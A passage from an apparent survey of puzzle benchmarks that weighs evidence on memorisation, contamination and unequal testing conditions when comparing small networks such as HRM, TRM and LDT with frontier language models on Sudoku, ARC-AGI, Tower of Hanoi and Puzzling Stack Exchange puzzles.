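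Ren and Liu trace the problem to HRM's training. HRM is trained in every round to produce the full solution of a hard puzzle, so it gets little practice at leaving a correct grid unchanged. When they added copies of the training puzzles with some blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 54.5% to 59.9%. LDT's training already included partly solved puzzles like these.

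HRM solves hard puzzles but fails trivial ones. It can't have memorised the hard ones, because Wang and colleagues kept the test puzzles and their equivalents out of its training. Its failures can look like a sign of memorisation, but they came from training on a narrow range of problems, and a frontier model could fail in the same way. A graded test should therefore include tiers easier than the training set as well as harder ones.

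Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to guess rather than reason. Its failures on easy puzzles support the narrower conclusion that it had not learned the rules of Sudoku in a form that works on every grid.

### Frontier scores by tier

Several benchmarks report frontier models' scores on generated puzzles by difficulty tier. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) uses six kinds of grid puzzle, with 50 instances of each kind in each of three tiers. The harder tiers have larger boards, usually growing from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 to 10 × 10, and puzzles generated to need longer chains of deduction. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels, from "trivial" to "human hard". Srivastava and colleagues sorted their 44 BeyondBench tasks into easy, medium and hard suites.

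| Test | Model | Accuracy, from easiest tier to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| TopoBench | GPT-5-mini | 71%, 44%, 24% |
| TopoBench | DeepSeek V3.2 | 58%, 37%, 10% |
| 21 grid puzzles | GPT-5 | 83.8%, 69.5%, 58.1%, 5.7% |
| BeyondBench | GPT-5 | 97.3%, 81.7%, 71.7% |

All of these models are older than those Davis and colleagues tested in October 2026, so the way their scores decline is more informative than the scores themselves.

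The averages hide large differences between puzzles. In TopoBench, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on Undead, a puzzle about lines of sight through mirrors, fell from 88% in the easy tier to 52% in the hard tier. On Galaxies, where the solver divides a grid into symmetrical regions, it fell from 58% in the easy tier to zero in the medium tier.

BeyondBench's easy suite consists of tasks such as sums and counting, while its hard suite includes Sudoku and graph colouring, so the decline from 97.3% to 71.7% is partly due to the different kinds of task. Srivastava and colleagues also report that models scoring above 90% on published tests such as GSM8K reach only about 50% on newly generated tasks, and conclude that the published tests exaggerate reasoning ability. But the new tasks come from the hard suite and are harder than school mathematics as well as newer, so these scores can't be used to determine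 how much of the gap is due to contamination.

### What a falling curve can show

A drop in accuracy from easy to hard tiers can look like evidence of memorisation. Small instances of a puzzle are common on the web and large ones are rare, so a model that relied on memory would do well on the small ones and fail on the rest. The best-known version of this argument is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, with 25 attempts per model at each size. Accuracy eventually fell to almost zero on every puzzle. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although most were far below their output limits.

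Two of the puzzles gave very different results. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

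This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their puzzles aren't well suited to testing it. They chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but the standard Tower of Hanoi has only one instance for each number of discs, and River Crossing has only one for each combination of pairs and boat size. A tester can create a larger instance but not a new one of the same size. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem in the Tower of Hanoi by using random starting positions.

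#### Length limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the test design caused much of the collapse. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. Twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the full solution for 13 exceeds a 64,000-token limit. That limit doesn't explain why most models failed before nine discs, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen's explanation is that models often cut long lists short, and one model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

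Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, to test whether they could give the method without listing every move. Their accuracy was very high, although there were few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models could have recalled the program from training.

Lawsen also found that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. This error invalidates the results for those sizes, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs, which is solvable.

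In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. Success still fell sharply at around eight discs, so the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, with failures from four discs onwards. In most of these trials, the copies made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

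Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on solvable River Crossing puzzles, even with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. Worked solutions for 100 pairs are surely rarer on the web than solutions for five, so a scarcity of published solutions can't explain this pattern. Scarcity could still explain some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures, because the two models had different training data.

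#### Compounding errors and real difficulty

As in long multiplication, occasional errors can add up to a collapse in accuracy on harder problems. If a model got each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.5% of the time, whatever the number of discs, and never corrected a mistake, it would solve 86% of puzzles with five discs, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and fewer than 1% with ten. This would look like a sudden loss of ability, although the model's accuracy on each move would be the same throughout.

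Shojaee and colleagues found that the models' performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same point even when the prompt included the algorithm, which fits this explanation. If the models had failed because they didn't know the method, the algorithm should have helped. But a constant error rate is too simple, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

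Larger puzzles can also be harder to read. Maniparambil and colleagues gave models a tool that listed the remaining constraints in Bridges, a puzzle about connecting numbered islands. This tool improved accuracy in the hard tier by 10%, while one that only drew the current grid reduced it. They conclude that the main obstacle was extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning about them. If so, part of the decline on larger boards comes from presenting a two-dimensional puzzle as text.

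LDT is a useful control because its training data are known. It was trained on Snowflake puzzles with 4 to 6 hexagons, and its accuracy fell from 99.3% on puzzles with 7 hexagons to 50.0% on those with 10. It had seen no puzzles with 7 to 10 hexagons in training, so the decline can't reflect a change from remembered puzzles to new ones. A falling curve alone is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model memorised the easier puzzles.

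### Comparing drops on matched sets

A better design keeps difficulty constant and changes only whether the model could have seen the problems. The tester generates a fresh set with the same distribution of difficulty as a public set, then runs both models on both sets. For puzzles, the tester rates every instance with the same solver and draws the same number from each difficulty tier for both sets. The small model must not have trained on either set.

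Suppose the results are as follows:

| Model | Public set | Fresh set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Small model | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

The small model can't have memorised any of the problems, so its 2-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the fresh set is. Subtracting it from the large model's 20-point drop leaves 18 points that contamination might explain. The large model also goes from leading by 10 points on the public set to trailing by 8 on the fresh one.

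#### Chance and sample size

An excess this large could still be due to chance. If the four scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 31 points with 200 problems in each set. With 50 problems in each set, it runs from about −9 to 45, so the true excess could be zero. A small network costs almost nothing to run, so the tester can measure its two scores on thousands of problems. This narrows the interval to about 9 to 27 points, with the frontier model still answering only 200 problems per set.

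#### Other causes of an excess drop

The fresh set may be harder for the large model but not for the small one. For example, its puzzles might need longer working, so that the large model reaches its token limit more often. A small network that outputs the whole grid at once has no such limit. HRM's trouble with nearly finished Sudokus shows that a puzzle's difficulty for a solver program, or for another model, only roughly predicts its difficulty for a particular network.

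Practice on similar problems could have the same effect. If the large model trained on many puzzles in the style of the public set, but not on the test puzzles themselves, it would do worse on a fresh set in a less familiar style. This would be task contamination rather than instance contamination. Changes in the service can also affect the comparison. If the tester runs the public set one month and the fresh set the next, the developer may have updated the model in between, or provider errors may be more frequent. Mixing the two sets in random order during a single run prevents this.

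The small model is also a poor control if it scores close to 100%. LDT solves nearly every Sudoku-Extreme puzzle, so it would probably also solve nearly every puzzle in a somewhat harder set. Its score would barely drop, and the tester would wrongly attribute the large model's whole drop to contamination. A weaker network with middling scores on both sets would be a better control.

The small model's training can bias the result in the opposite direction. If its training puzzles come from the same collection as the public set, its score may drop more on the fresh set than a difference in difficulty would explain. Subtracting that drop from the large model's would then hide some of the large model's contamination.

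Human contestants can sometimes serve as the comparison instead of a small model. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that language models did worse on the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better. They treat this as a possible sign that the 2024 questions had leaked into training data. The comparison is only roughly matched, because each edition has just 30 questions and different people took part each year.

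A model may be contaminated even if its accuracy shows no excess drop, because training on leaked problems can raise accuracy on unseen problems almost as much as on the leaked ones. This happened in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with short mystery stories.

#### Adding tiers to the design

Separate scores for each tier make the matched comparison more informative. Recall that leaked problems raise a score by c(m − a). Suppose that 30% of every tier has leaked (c) and that the model gets 95% of the leaked problems right (m). Its accuracy on unseen problems (a) is its score on the fresh set:

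| Tier | Fresh set | Public set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 points |
| Medium | 50% | 63.5% | 13.5 points |
| Hard | 10% | 35.5% | 25.5 points |

A leak spread evenly across the tiers raises the score most where the model is weakest, so it flattens the public curve. People often take the opposite pattern, a steep decline, as a sign of memorisation. The curve would also be flatter if hard puzzles leak more often than easy ones, as may be the case for Sudoku. Contamination makes the curve steeper only if the leaks are concentrated in the easier tiers, as Shojaee and colleagues suspected for River Crossing. The large model's score on fresh problems should then drop most in those tiers, unless it can already solve nearly all of them without relying on memory.

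## Hidden and later-published test sets

A program can generate new sums or Sudokus at any time, but people have to write puzzles like the ARC tasks, where each has its own rule. To test a model on puzzles of this kind that it could not have trained on, a tester can keep some secret or collect new ones after the model's training cutoff.

### How ARC keeps tasks secret

ARC Prize publishes some tasks from each edition of the test and withholds others. The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 public evaluation tasks and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

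| Set | Who can see the tasks | Which systems can take the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public evaluation | Anyone, with the answers | All |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize and the companies whose models it tests | All, including closed models |
| Private | A few trusted people | Only systems that run without internet access |

Closed models such as GPT and Claude run only on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send them the tasks over the internet. ARC Prize allows no internet access during tests on the private set, so the semi-private set is the strictest ARC test these models can take.

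ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to keep the tasks. Outsiders can't check whether providers comply, and ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It also leaves web search off, because a model's searches could expose the tasks. The provider receives the example grids and the test grid but not the solution, so a stored copy would be less useful for training than a public one. However, people could work out most of the missing solutions without much trouble.

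ARC Prize releases a new edition about once a year to limit the damage from leaks. It also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. But the gap can also narrow because models improve, since a model that solves nearly every task will score about the same on both sets.

Leaks of this kind could help any language model that ARC Prize tests through a provider's service, including some open models. ARC Prize ran HRM itself, however, and HRM's developers never saw the hidden tasks.

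### HRM and TRM on hidden tasks

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks in the first edition, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize then tested it on hidden tasks and published the results in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

| Test | Tasks | HRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public | 400 | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 100 | 32% |
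| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 120 | 2% |

The 9-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 can't be attributed to contamination alone, because ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty. In its current testing policy, ARC Prize states that the public tasks are easier and counts a difference of up to 10 points as good agreement. The hidden set is also small. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the drop is about −1 to 19 points, so chance could explain the whole drop.

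According to ARC Prize, a model that had overfitted to the public tasks could have fallen to about 10% or less on tasks its developers had never seen. HRM stayed well above that, so a large part of its ability carried over to the unseen tasks.

HRM's 2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks mainly reflects harder tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists HRM at 5.0% on the public tasks, which ARC Prize did match in difficulty with the semi-private ones. Each set has 120 tasks, so the difference is only three or four tasks.

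The choice of test set also affects how HRM ranks against language models. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists HRM at 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and o3-mini-high at 34.5%. The o3-mini-high score probably comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard, which uses semi-private tasks for frontier models. If so, the published comparison favoured HRM, which scored 32% on semi-private tasks, slightly below o3-mini-high.

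TRM's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44.6% to 37.0%, may have the same problem. ARC Prize trained its own TRM using the published recipe and reported scores of 40% on ARC-AGI-1 and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Jolicoeur-Martineau had reported 44.6% and 7.8% on the public tasks. Retraining the same design can produce differences of this size. An independent reproduction described in alphaXiv's *TRM Model for ARC-AGI-1* reached 43.0%, and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

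McGovern also entered TRM in the 2025 ARC Prize competition, where it solved 6.67% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or about 8 of 120. The competition allowed only about 1/32 of the computing needed to train TRM in full, so McGovern had to start from a network trained on public tasks and adapt it quickly to the hidden ones. The drop from 10% may therefore reflect limited computing as well as overfitting.

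Frontier models have since scored far higher than these small networks on ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%.

### Training on the test's own examples

HRM and TRM use the examples in an ARC task differently from a language model. A language model's prompt contains the task's demonstration pairs (before-and-after grids) and the test grid. HRM receives only one grid at a time, with an identifier that labels the task and any rotation, recolouring or other change made to it.

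During training, HRM learns a set of numbers for each identifier, adjusting them along with the rest of the network until it can turn the task's example inputs into the right outputs. At test time, it receives the test grid with the same identifier. It can't attempt a task whose identifier it has never trained on.

Wang and colleagues therefore had to include the evaluation tasks in the training data. They trained HRM on the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks: 400 from the public training set, 160 from ConceptARC, a related collection, and the 400 evaluation tasks. They left out the test grids and answers of the evaluation tasks, so ARC Prize does not consider this a leak. ARC Prize had to do the same with the hidden tasks, which is partly why its run on 100 of them took more than nine hours.

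To find out how much the other 560 tasks contributed, ARC Prize trained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone. HRM scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. It therefore reached about three-quarters of its full score without examples from outside the test. Some of the 31% may still come from similarities among the evaluation tasks. ARC Prize guessed that training a separate network on each task would give about 21%, but did not try it.

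ARC Prize's conclusion that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks" is misleadingly worded, because HRM never saw the correct answers to the test grids. It had to learn something from the demonstration pairs that also worked on a new grid.

#### Removing the task identifier

TRM uses identifiers in the same way. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a TRM network that ARC Prize had trained and released. It solved 40.00% of the 400 public tasks with the correct identifiers, but none with a blank or random identifier.

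TRM's final answer is the most common one across 1,000 transformed versions of the puzzle, each with its own identifier. This vote scored 10.75 points higher than a single pass over the original grid, but it couldn't compensate for wrong identifiers.

The zero confirms that TRM stores what it has learned about each task under that task's identifier. It doesn't show whether TRM learned a rule or something narrower, because the identifier is TRM's only source of information about which rule to apply. A person who saw the test grid without the demonstration pairs would usually fail too, and giving TRM a random identifier is like showing that person the examples from another task.

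Roye-Azar and colleagues write that their result does not imply label leakage, which would mean that TRM had trained on the test answers. They compare the identifier to a key that retrieves a small program for each task, though they didn't look inside the network to check.

#### Adaptation or narrow fitting?

One reading is that HRM and TRM adapt to each task in a way the test permits. The demonstration pairs are part of the question, and every solver has to use them. Language models receive them in the prompt, while small networks train on them. The best entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions also trained on the demonstration pairs of the test tasks.

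HRM solved 32% of the semi-private tasks after training on their demonstration pairs. These tasks are hidden, so nobody could have tuned it to them in advance. Chollet and colleagues also describe CompressARC, a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains on a single task. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, so a network can learn some ARC rules from a few examples without training on other puzzles.

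The other reading is that these networks fit the test narrowly and learn little that would help with a different one. McGovern tried adapting TRM to new tasks by training only the numbers attached to the identifiers. If the rest of the network had learned a general set of grid operations, new identifiers should have been enough to select the right ones. But the score was close to zero, and McGovern had to retrain the whole network. Starting from a network trained on other tasks still sped up learning, so some of what it had learned was reusable.

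Both readings fit the evidence. HRM's and TRM's scores are legitimate under ARC's rules. They show that a tiny network can learn a rule from a few examples if it trains on them for long enough, but not that it could work out a new rule without such training, as a language model must when it reads the task in a prompt. A table that lists these scores alongside language models' scores under "reasoning" hides this difference, even if every test answer stayed secret.

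### Practice on similar tasks

Even when the test tasks are hidden, developers can train on similar public ones. If the public and hidden tasks are very alike, a model trained heavily on the public ones may do well on the hidden ones without having seen them. Chollet and colleagues believe that such training has inflated frontier models' ARC scores, whether or not developers intended it.

Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives the grids as integers, and ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless labelled 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme, so its training data very probably included ARC material. This is evidence of task contamination but not of leaked hidden tasks, and the model could also have learned the colours from web pages that describe the format. Chollet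 and colleagues can't say how much this familiarity raised the score.

ARC Prize matched the public and hidden evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, so a drop in score from the public set to the hidden one is easier to interpret than on ARC-AGI-1. But if the tasks are also similar in kind, practice on the public set will help more with the hidden tasks, and the drop will understate the effect of that practice.

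#### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If secrecy protected a benchmark well, private benchmarks might be expected to remain useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no sign of this in a study of 60 language-model benchmarks. They measured saturation, which is the loss of a benchmark's ability to distinguish between the best models. For each benchmark, they computed

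S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. S is close to 1 when the top five models score about the same. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Public and private benchmarks had similar values, and the researchers concluded that hiding the test data doesn't appear to prevent saturation.

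The study is weak evidence about private tests and can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy, because only 4 of its 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

The measure also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85%, their method gives S = 0.80, which counts as high saturation. Using 400 in the formula instead of its square root, 20, would give S = 0.01. When the researchers tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

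Saturation is also different from contamination. A benchmark can saturate because models have mastered the task, and a leak that helps only one developer's model would spread the scores out. So the study doesn't show that private tests leak as much as public ones, but it fits the view of Chollet and colleagues that secrecy alone can't keep a test difficult once developers know what kind of questions it contains.

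### Puzzles posted after the cutoff

A tester who can't keep puzzles secret can use puzzles published after the model's training ended. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers, logic puzzles and other problems for each other to solve. The person who posts a puzzle usually knows the answer and marks the correct reply. Every puzzle has a posting date, so the researchers could compare old puzzles with new ones.

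The collection includes 254 puzzles posted in May and June 2026. According to the developers, six of the nine models tested had training cutoffs before May. The other three had cutoffs in June, so their training data could have included some of the new puzzles.

The researchers tested the models on only the 56 of the 254 new puzzles that had a short answer, a question of moderate length and no images. For comparison, they used 163 puzzles from 2020 or earlier.

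| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 or earlier | May–June 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Before May 2026 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before May 2026 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Before May 2026 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Before May 2026 | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 |
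| Claude Sonnet 5 | Before May 2026 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Before May 2026 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 |

All nine models did worse on the new puzzles, which is what contamination of the old ones would produce. But the models attempted the same puzzles and tended to fail on the same ones, so the nine drops are not independent evidence. A slightly harder batch of new puzzles would also lower every score.

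Results from the three models with June cutoffs suggest that the drops were partly due to difficulty. If the drops came from training on the old puzzles but not the new ones, these models' scores should have dropped less than the others', because they might have been trained on some of the new puzzles too. Their average drop was about 15 points, compared with 11 for the six models with earlier cutoffs. With so few models, this difference means little, and a June cutoff doesn't guarantee that the training data included many puzzles from May. But the pattern doesn't support contamination as the main cause.

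Only the drops for Grok 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were larger than twice their standard error. Of these three, only Claude Sonnet 5 had a cutoff before the new puzzles appeared. In an earlier run on more puzzles, it scored 52.6% on those from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% on those from 2021 to 2024. All of those puzzles were online before its cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain the decline. Older puzzles may have been copied more often, or newer ones may be harder.

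Sharma and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty and present the comparison as a diagnostic that will improve as the website adds puzzles.

### The limits of a later date

Small samples are hard to avoid. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point drop, a tester would need nearly 200 new puzzles, even with unlimited old ones. Puzzling Stack Exchange produced 56 suitable puzzles in two months, so collecting 200 would take about seven months. By then, developers would probably have released newer models with cutoffs after many of the puzzles were published. A hidden set can stay out of training data for longer because nobody publishes it.

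The difficulty of human-written puzzles can also change over time. The people who post on a website change, and some may now try their puzzles on a chatbot and post only those it fails. A solver program can rate the difficulty of Sudokus but not of riddles, so one alternative is to have people attempt both the older and newer sets, as Zhang and colleagues did with school mathematics problems.

Training cutoff dates are uncertain. Testers usually have to rely on the developer's stated cutoff, which may describe only the main stage of training. If later stages used newer text, puzzles posted after that date could still be in the training data. Puzzles posted after the model's release are safer, although developers can update a model without changing its name.

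The date a test was posted does not by itself show whether a small specialised model has trained on it. HRM can be trained on a puzzle written yesterday, and it would have to train on a new ARC task's demonstration pairs before it could attempt the test grid. Checking for contamination therefore requires the list of problems and examples that its developers used in training.

A new puzzle may reuse an old idea. Someone can post a well-known riddle with different names, or a cipher that uses a familiar trick, and Sharma and colleagues did not control for reposted variants. A model that has memorised the original could solve such a puzzle without much reasoning, which would inflate its score on the new set. The drop from the old set would then understate the effect of contamination. Rising difficulty makes the drop too large. A tester can't tell from the two scores alone how far these errors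 cancel out.

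## Unequal training, tools and scoring

A test that no model has seen can still be unfair. The small model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles, or the large model may run out of time before answering. These faults can favour either model, so removing contamination isn't enough to show which one reasons better.

### Training on the task

HRM, TRM and LDT are trained on puzzles like those in the test, while a frontier model gets a short prompt and has had an unknown amount of training on such puzzles. A difference in score therefore reflects both the models' designs and their training.

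Comparisons between small networks can avoid unequal training. Wang and colleagues gave an ordinary transformer the same training as HRM, so the transformer's score of zero on Sudoku-Extreme is better evidence for HRM's design than any language model's score.

Davis and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained each copy either on 1,000 natural Sudoku-Extreme puzzles or on easier versions with fewer blanks. The table shows each copy's results on 256 test puzzles of the kind it had trained on, with 32 attempts per puzzle.

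| Blank cells | Attempts correct | Puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| 16 | 55.9% | 71.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| 45–64 (natural puzzles) | 0% | 0% |

The near-perfect score with one blank shows that the training and scoring worked, but the experiment has limits besides the model's small size and the lack of working in its examples. The researchers trained each copy only once and used no augmentation. Qwen also received much less training than LDT, with about 16,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with about 2 million partly solved grids.

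The copy trained on natural puzzles also became unstable. The share of its answers in the wrong format rose from 0.6% after 6 passes through the training set to 55% after 16. Better training settings might have helped, although the copy solved only one test puzzle at any of the eight points where the researchers tested it.

Davis and colleagues compare Qwen's score of zero with the 96.5% that LDT scored when it also trained without augmentation. But that version still relabelled and rotated each test puzzle while solving it. Without relabelling and rotation, LDT solved 31.6% of the puzzles. That is the fairer comparison, though LDT still had its search procedure. The experiment is good evidence that LDT learns more from a small set of solved puzzles than a small language model does.

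Giving both models equal training is difficult because the tester's choice of training data for the large model affects its score. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

### Tools

Access to tools changes what a test measures. If a model has a calculator, a ten-digit multiplication mainly tests whether it copies the numbers correctly. If it can run code, it can write a Sudoku solver that does the searching for it.

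| Condition | Question it answers | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Can the model carry out the search or calculation itself? | A small network |
| A program that reports broken rules | Can the model correct its mistakes when it learns of them? | A small network with the same help |
| Code or a calculator | Will the user get the right answer? | A conventional solver |

A frontier model that can write and run code would very probably solve almost all of Sudoku-Extreme, since Sudoku solvers are a common programming exercise. The contamination concern would then be that the model might have memorised a solver, which would work even on puzzles it had never seen.

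LDT only partly fits the first row, because an ordinary program manages its search. A language model without tools has to track its guesses in its own text.

#### Restricting the method as well as the tools

Some testers have banned certain solving methods as well as code. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) compares a small Sudoku model with several language models. The prompt for the language models asks for techniques that human solvers use and forbids even simulating backtracking. The small model works by trial and error, as the paper's title indicates, so the language models were not allowed to use the same method.

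GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved none of 1,000 puzzles under these rules. Three reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, each failed all 10 of their puzzles. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten puzzles in a row about one time in 20, so the reasoning models' scores of zero are weak evidence even about this restricted task.

#### The effect of a checker

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested language models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. In one condition, the model had to give all its moves in a single answer. In the other, it could make moves one at a time, use a program to check which rules it had broken and where, and start again. Waugh ran two leading models on the same 84 puzzles in both conditions.

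| Model | Single answer | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 20.2% | 56.0% |

Claude scored higher than GPT-5.2 without the checker but lower with it, so the ranking depended on the tool. The scores come from single runs in which many requests failed for technical reasons, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Reasoning settings mattered at least as much. On the full set of 300 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% in a single answer with extended thinking and 0.3%, or one puzzle, without it. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% with no reasoning and 27.0% at its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models that scored zero on every test in April 2026. Waugh's results make it more likely that those models were running with reasoning switched off.

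A poorly chosen tool can also lower a score. In the Bridges tests by Maniparambil and colleagues, a model solved 40% of 50 hard puzzles without tools, but 26% when it could edit the board and had to work out the constraints from the grid.

#### Writing programs

Writing code doesn't always help. *PuzzlePlex* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 15 mostly unfamiliar puzzles and games. The models either chose moves themselves or wrote programs to play, with 32 programs per model for each puzzle. The table shows scores on the harder versions of the single-player puzzles that involve no chance, where 1 is the best performance.

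| System | Choosing moves | Average program | Best of 32 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Program written by the researchers | – | 0.83 | – |

A typical program did worse than the model that wrote it, though for two of the three models the best of 32 programs did better. These models are from 2025 and had no published strategies to copy for most of the puzzles. Code should help much more with Sudoku, where good solvers are easy to find.

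Tools can also hide differences between models. Srivastava and colleagues found that removing tools reduced accuracy by 43.95% for GPT-5-nano and by 16.81% for the much larger GPT-5. Their main results for these models include runs with tools, and in those results GPT-5-nano trails GPT-5 by less than two points. GPT-5's score of 71.7% on their hard tasks therefore isn't directly comparable with the scores of models that had no tools.

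Testers can record whether a model used tools or code. Sharma and colleagues switched tools off for their puzzle tests, logged tool requests in every run, and found none. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzle games, gives additional scores that leave out levels where code computed the winning moves.

### Missing and malformed answers

Most tables count a missing answer as wrong. This is reasonable for a user who needs an answer, but it can understate how well a model reasons. In Waugh's single-answer test, 35% of requests to GPT-5.2 at its highest setting failed before returning anything. All the failures came after one to four hours, which suggests a time limit on the provider's servers. GPT-5.2 solved 27.0% of all puzzles but about 42% of those it answered. The second figure probably overstates its ability, because harder puzzles take longer and so are more likely to fail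 this way.

The October 2026 test had the same problem, since the frontier models lost Sudoku puzzles to token limits and provider errors. If they had solved every puzzle lost this way, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 82%, GPT-6 Astra 80% and GPT-6.1 Sol 66%. LDT would still lead, but TRM might not.

The same reasoning applies to the maze grids with a missing character. Even if all of them contained a correct route, no frontier model would have scored above 62%, below LDT's 99.8%. Asking the models for a list of directions instead of a drawing of the whole maze would remove most of this uncertainty.

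A tester can also leave out problems whose answers are too long. Srivastava and colleagues do this when the expected answer would use more than 85% of a model's output limit. For a model limited to 32,000 tokens, they stop at eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi. This excludes tasks that are impossible within the limit, like some of those in the test by Shojaee and colleagues, but a model can still use up its limit while reasoning.

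Reasoning limits can also differ between language models. Sharma and colleagues ran the newer models at medium effort where they could set it, but three older Claude models had no limit on their thinking. Comparisons between the two groups may therefore understate the newer models' lead.

### Which maze routes count

A maze in Maze-Hard can have millions of equally short routes. Wang and colleagues write that any valid shortest route is correct. According to Davis and colleagues, however, the scoring for HRM and TRM accepts only the route stored in the dataset. They retrained both networks and scored them under both rules:

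| Network | Any shortest route | Stored route only |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 84.6% | 16.7% |
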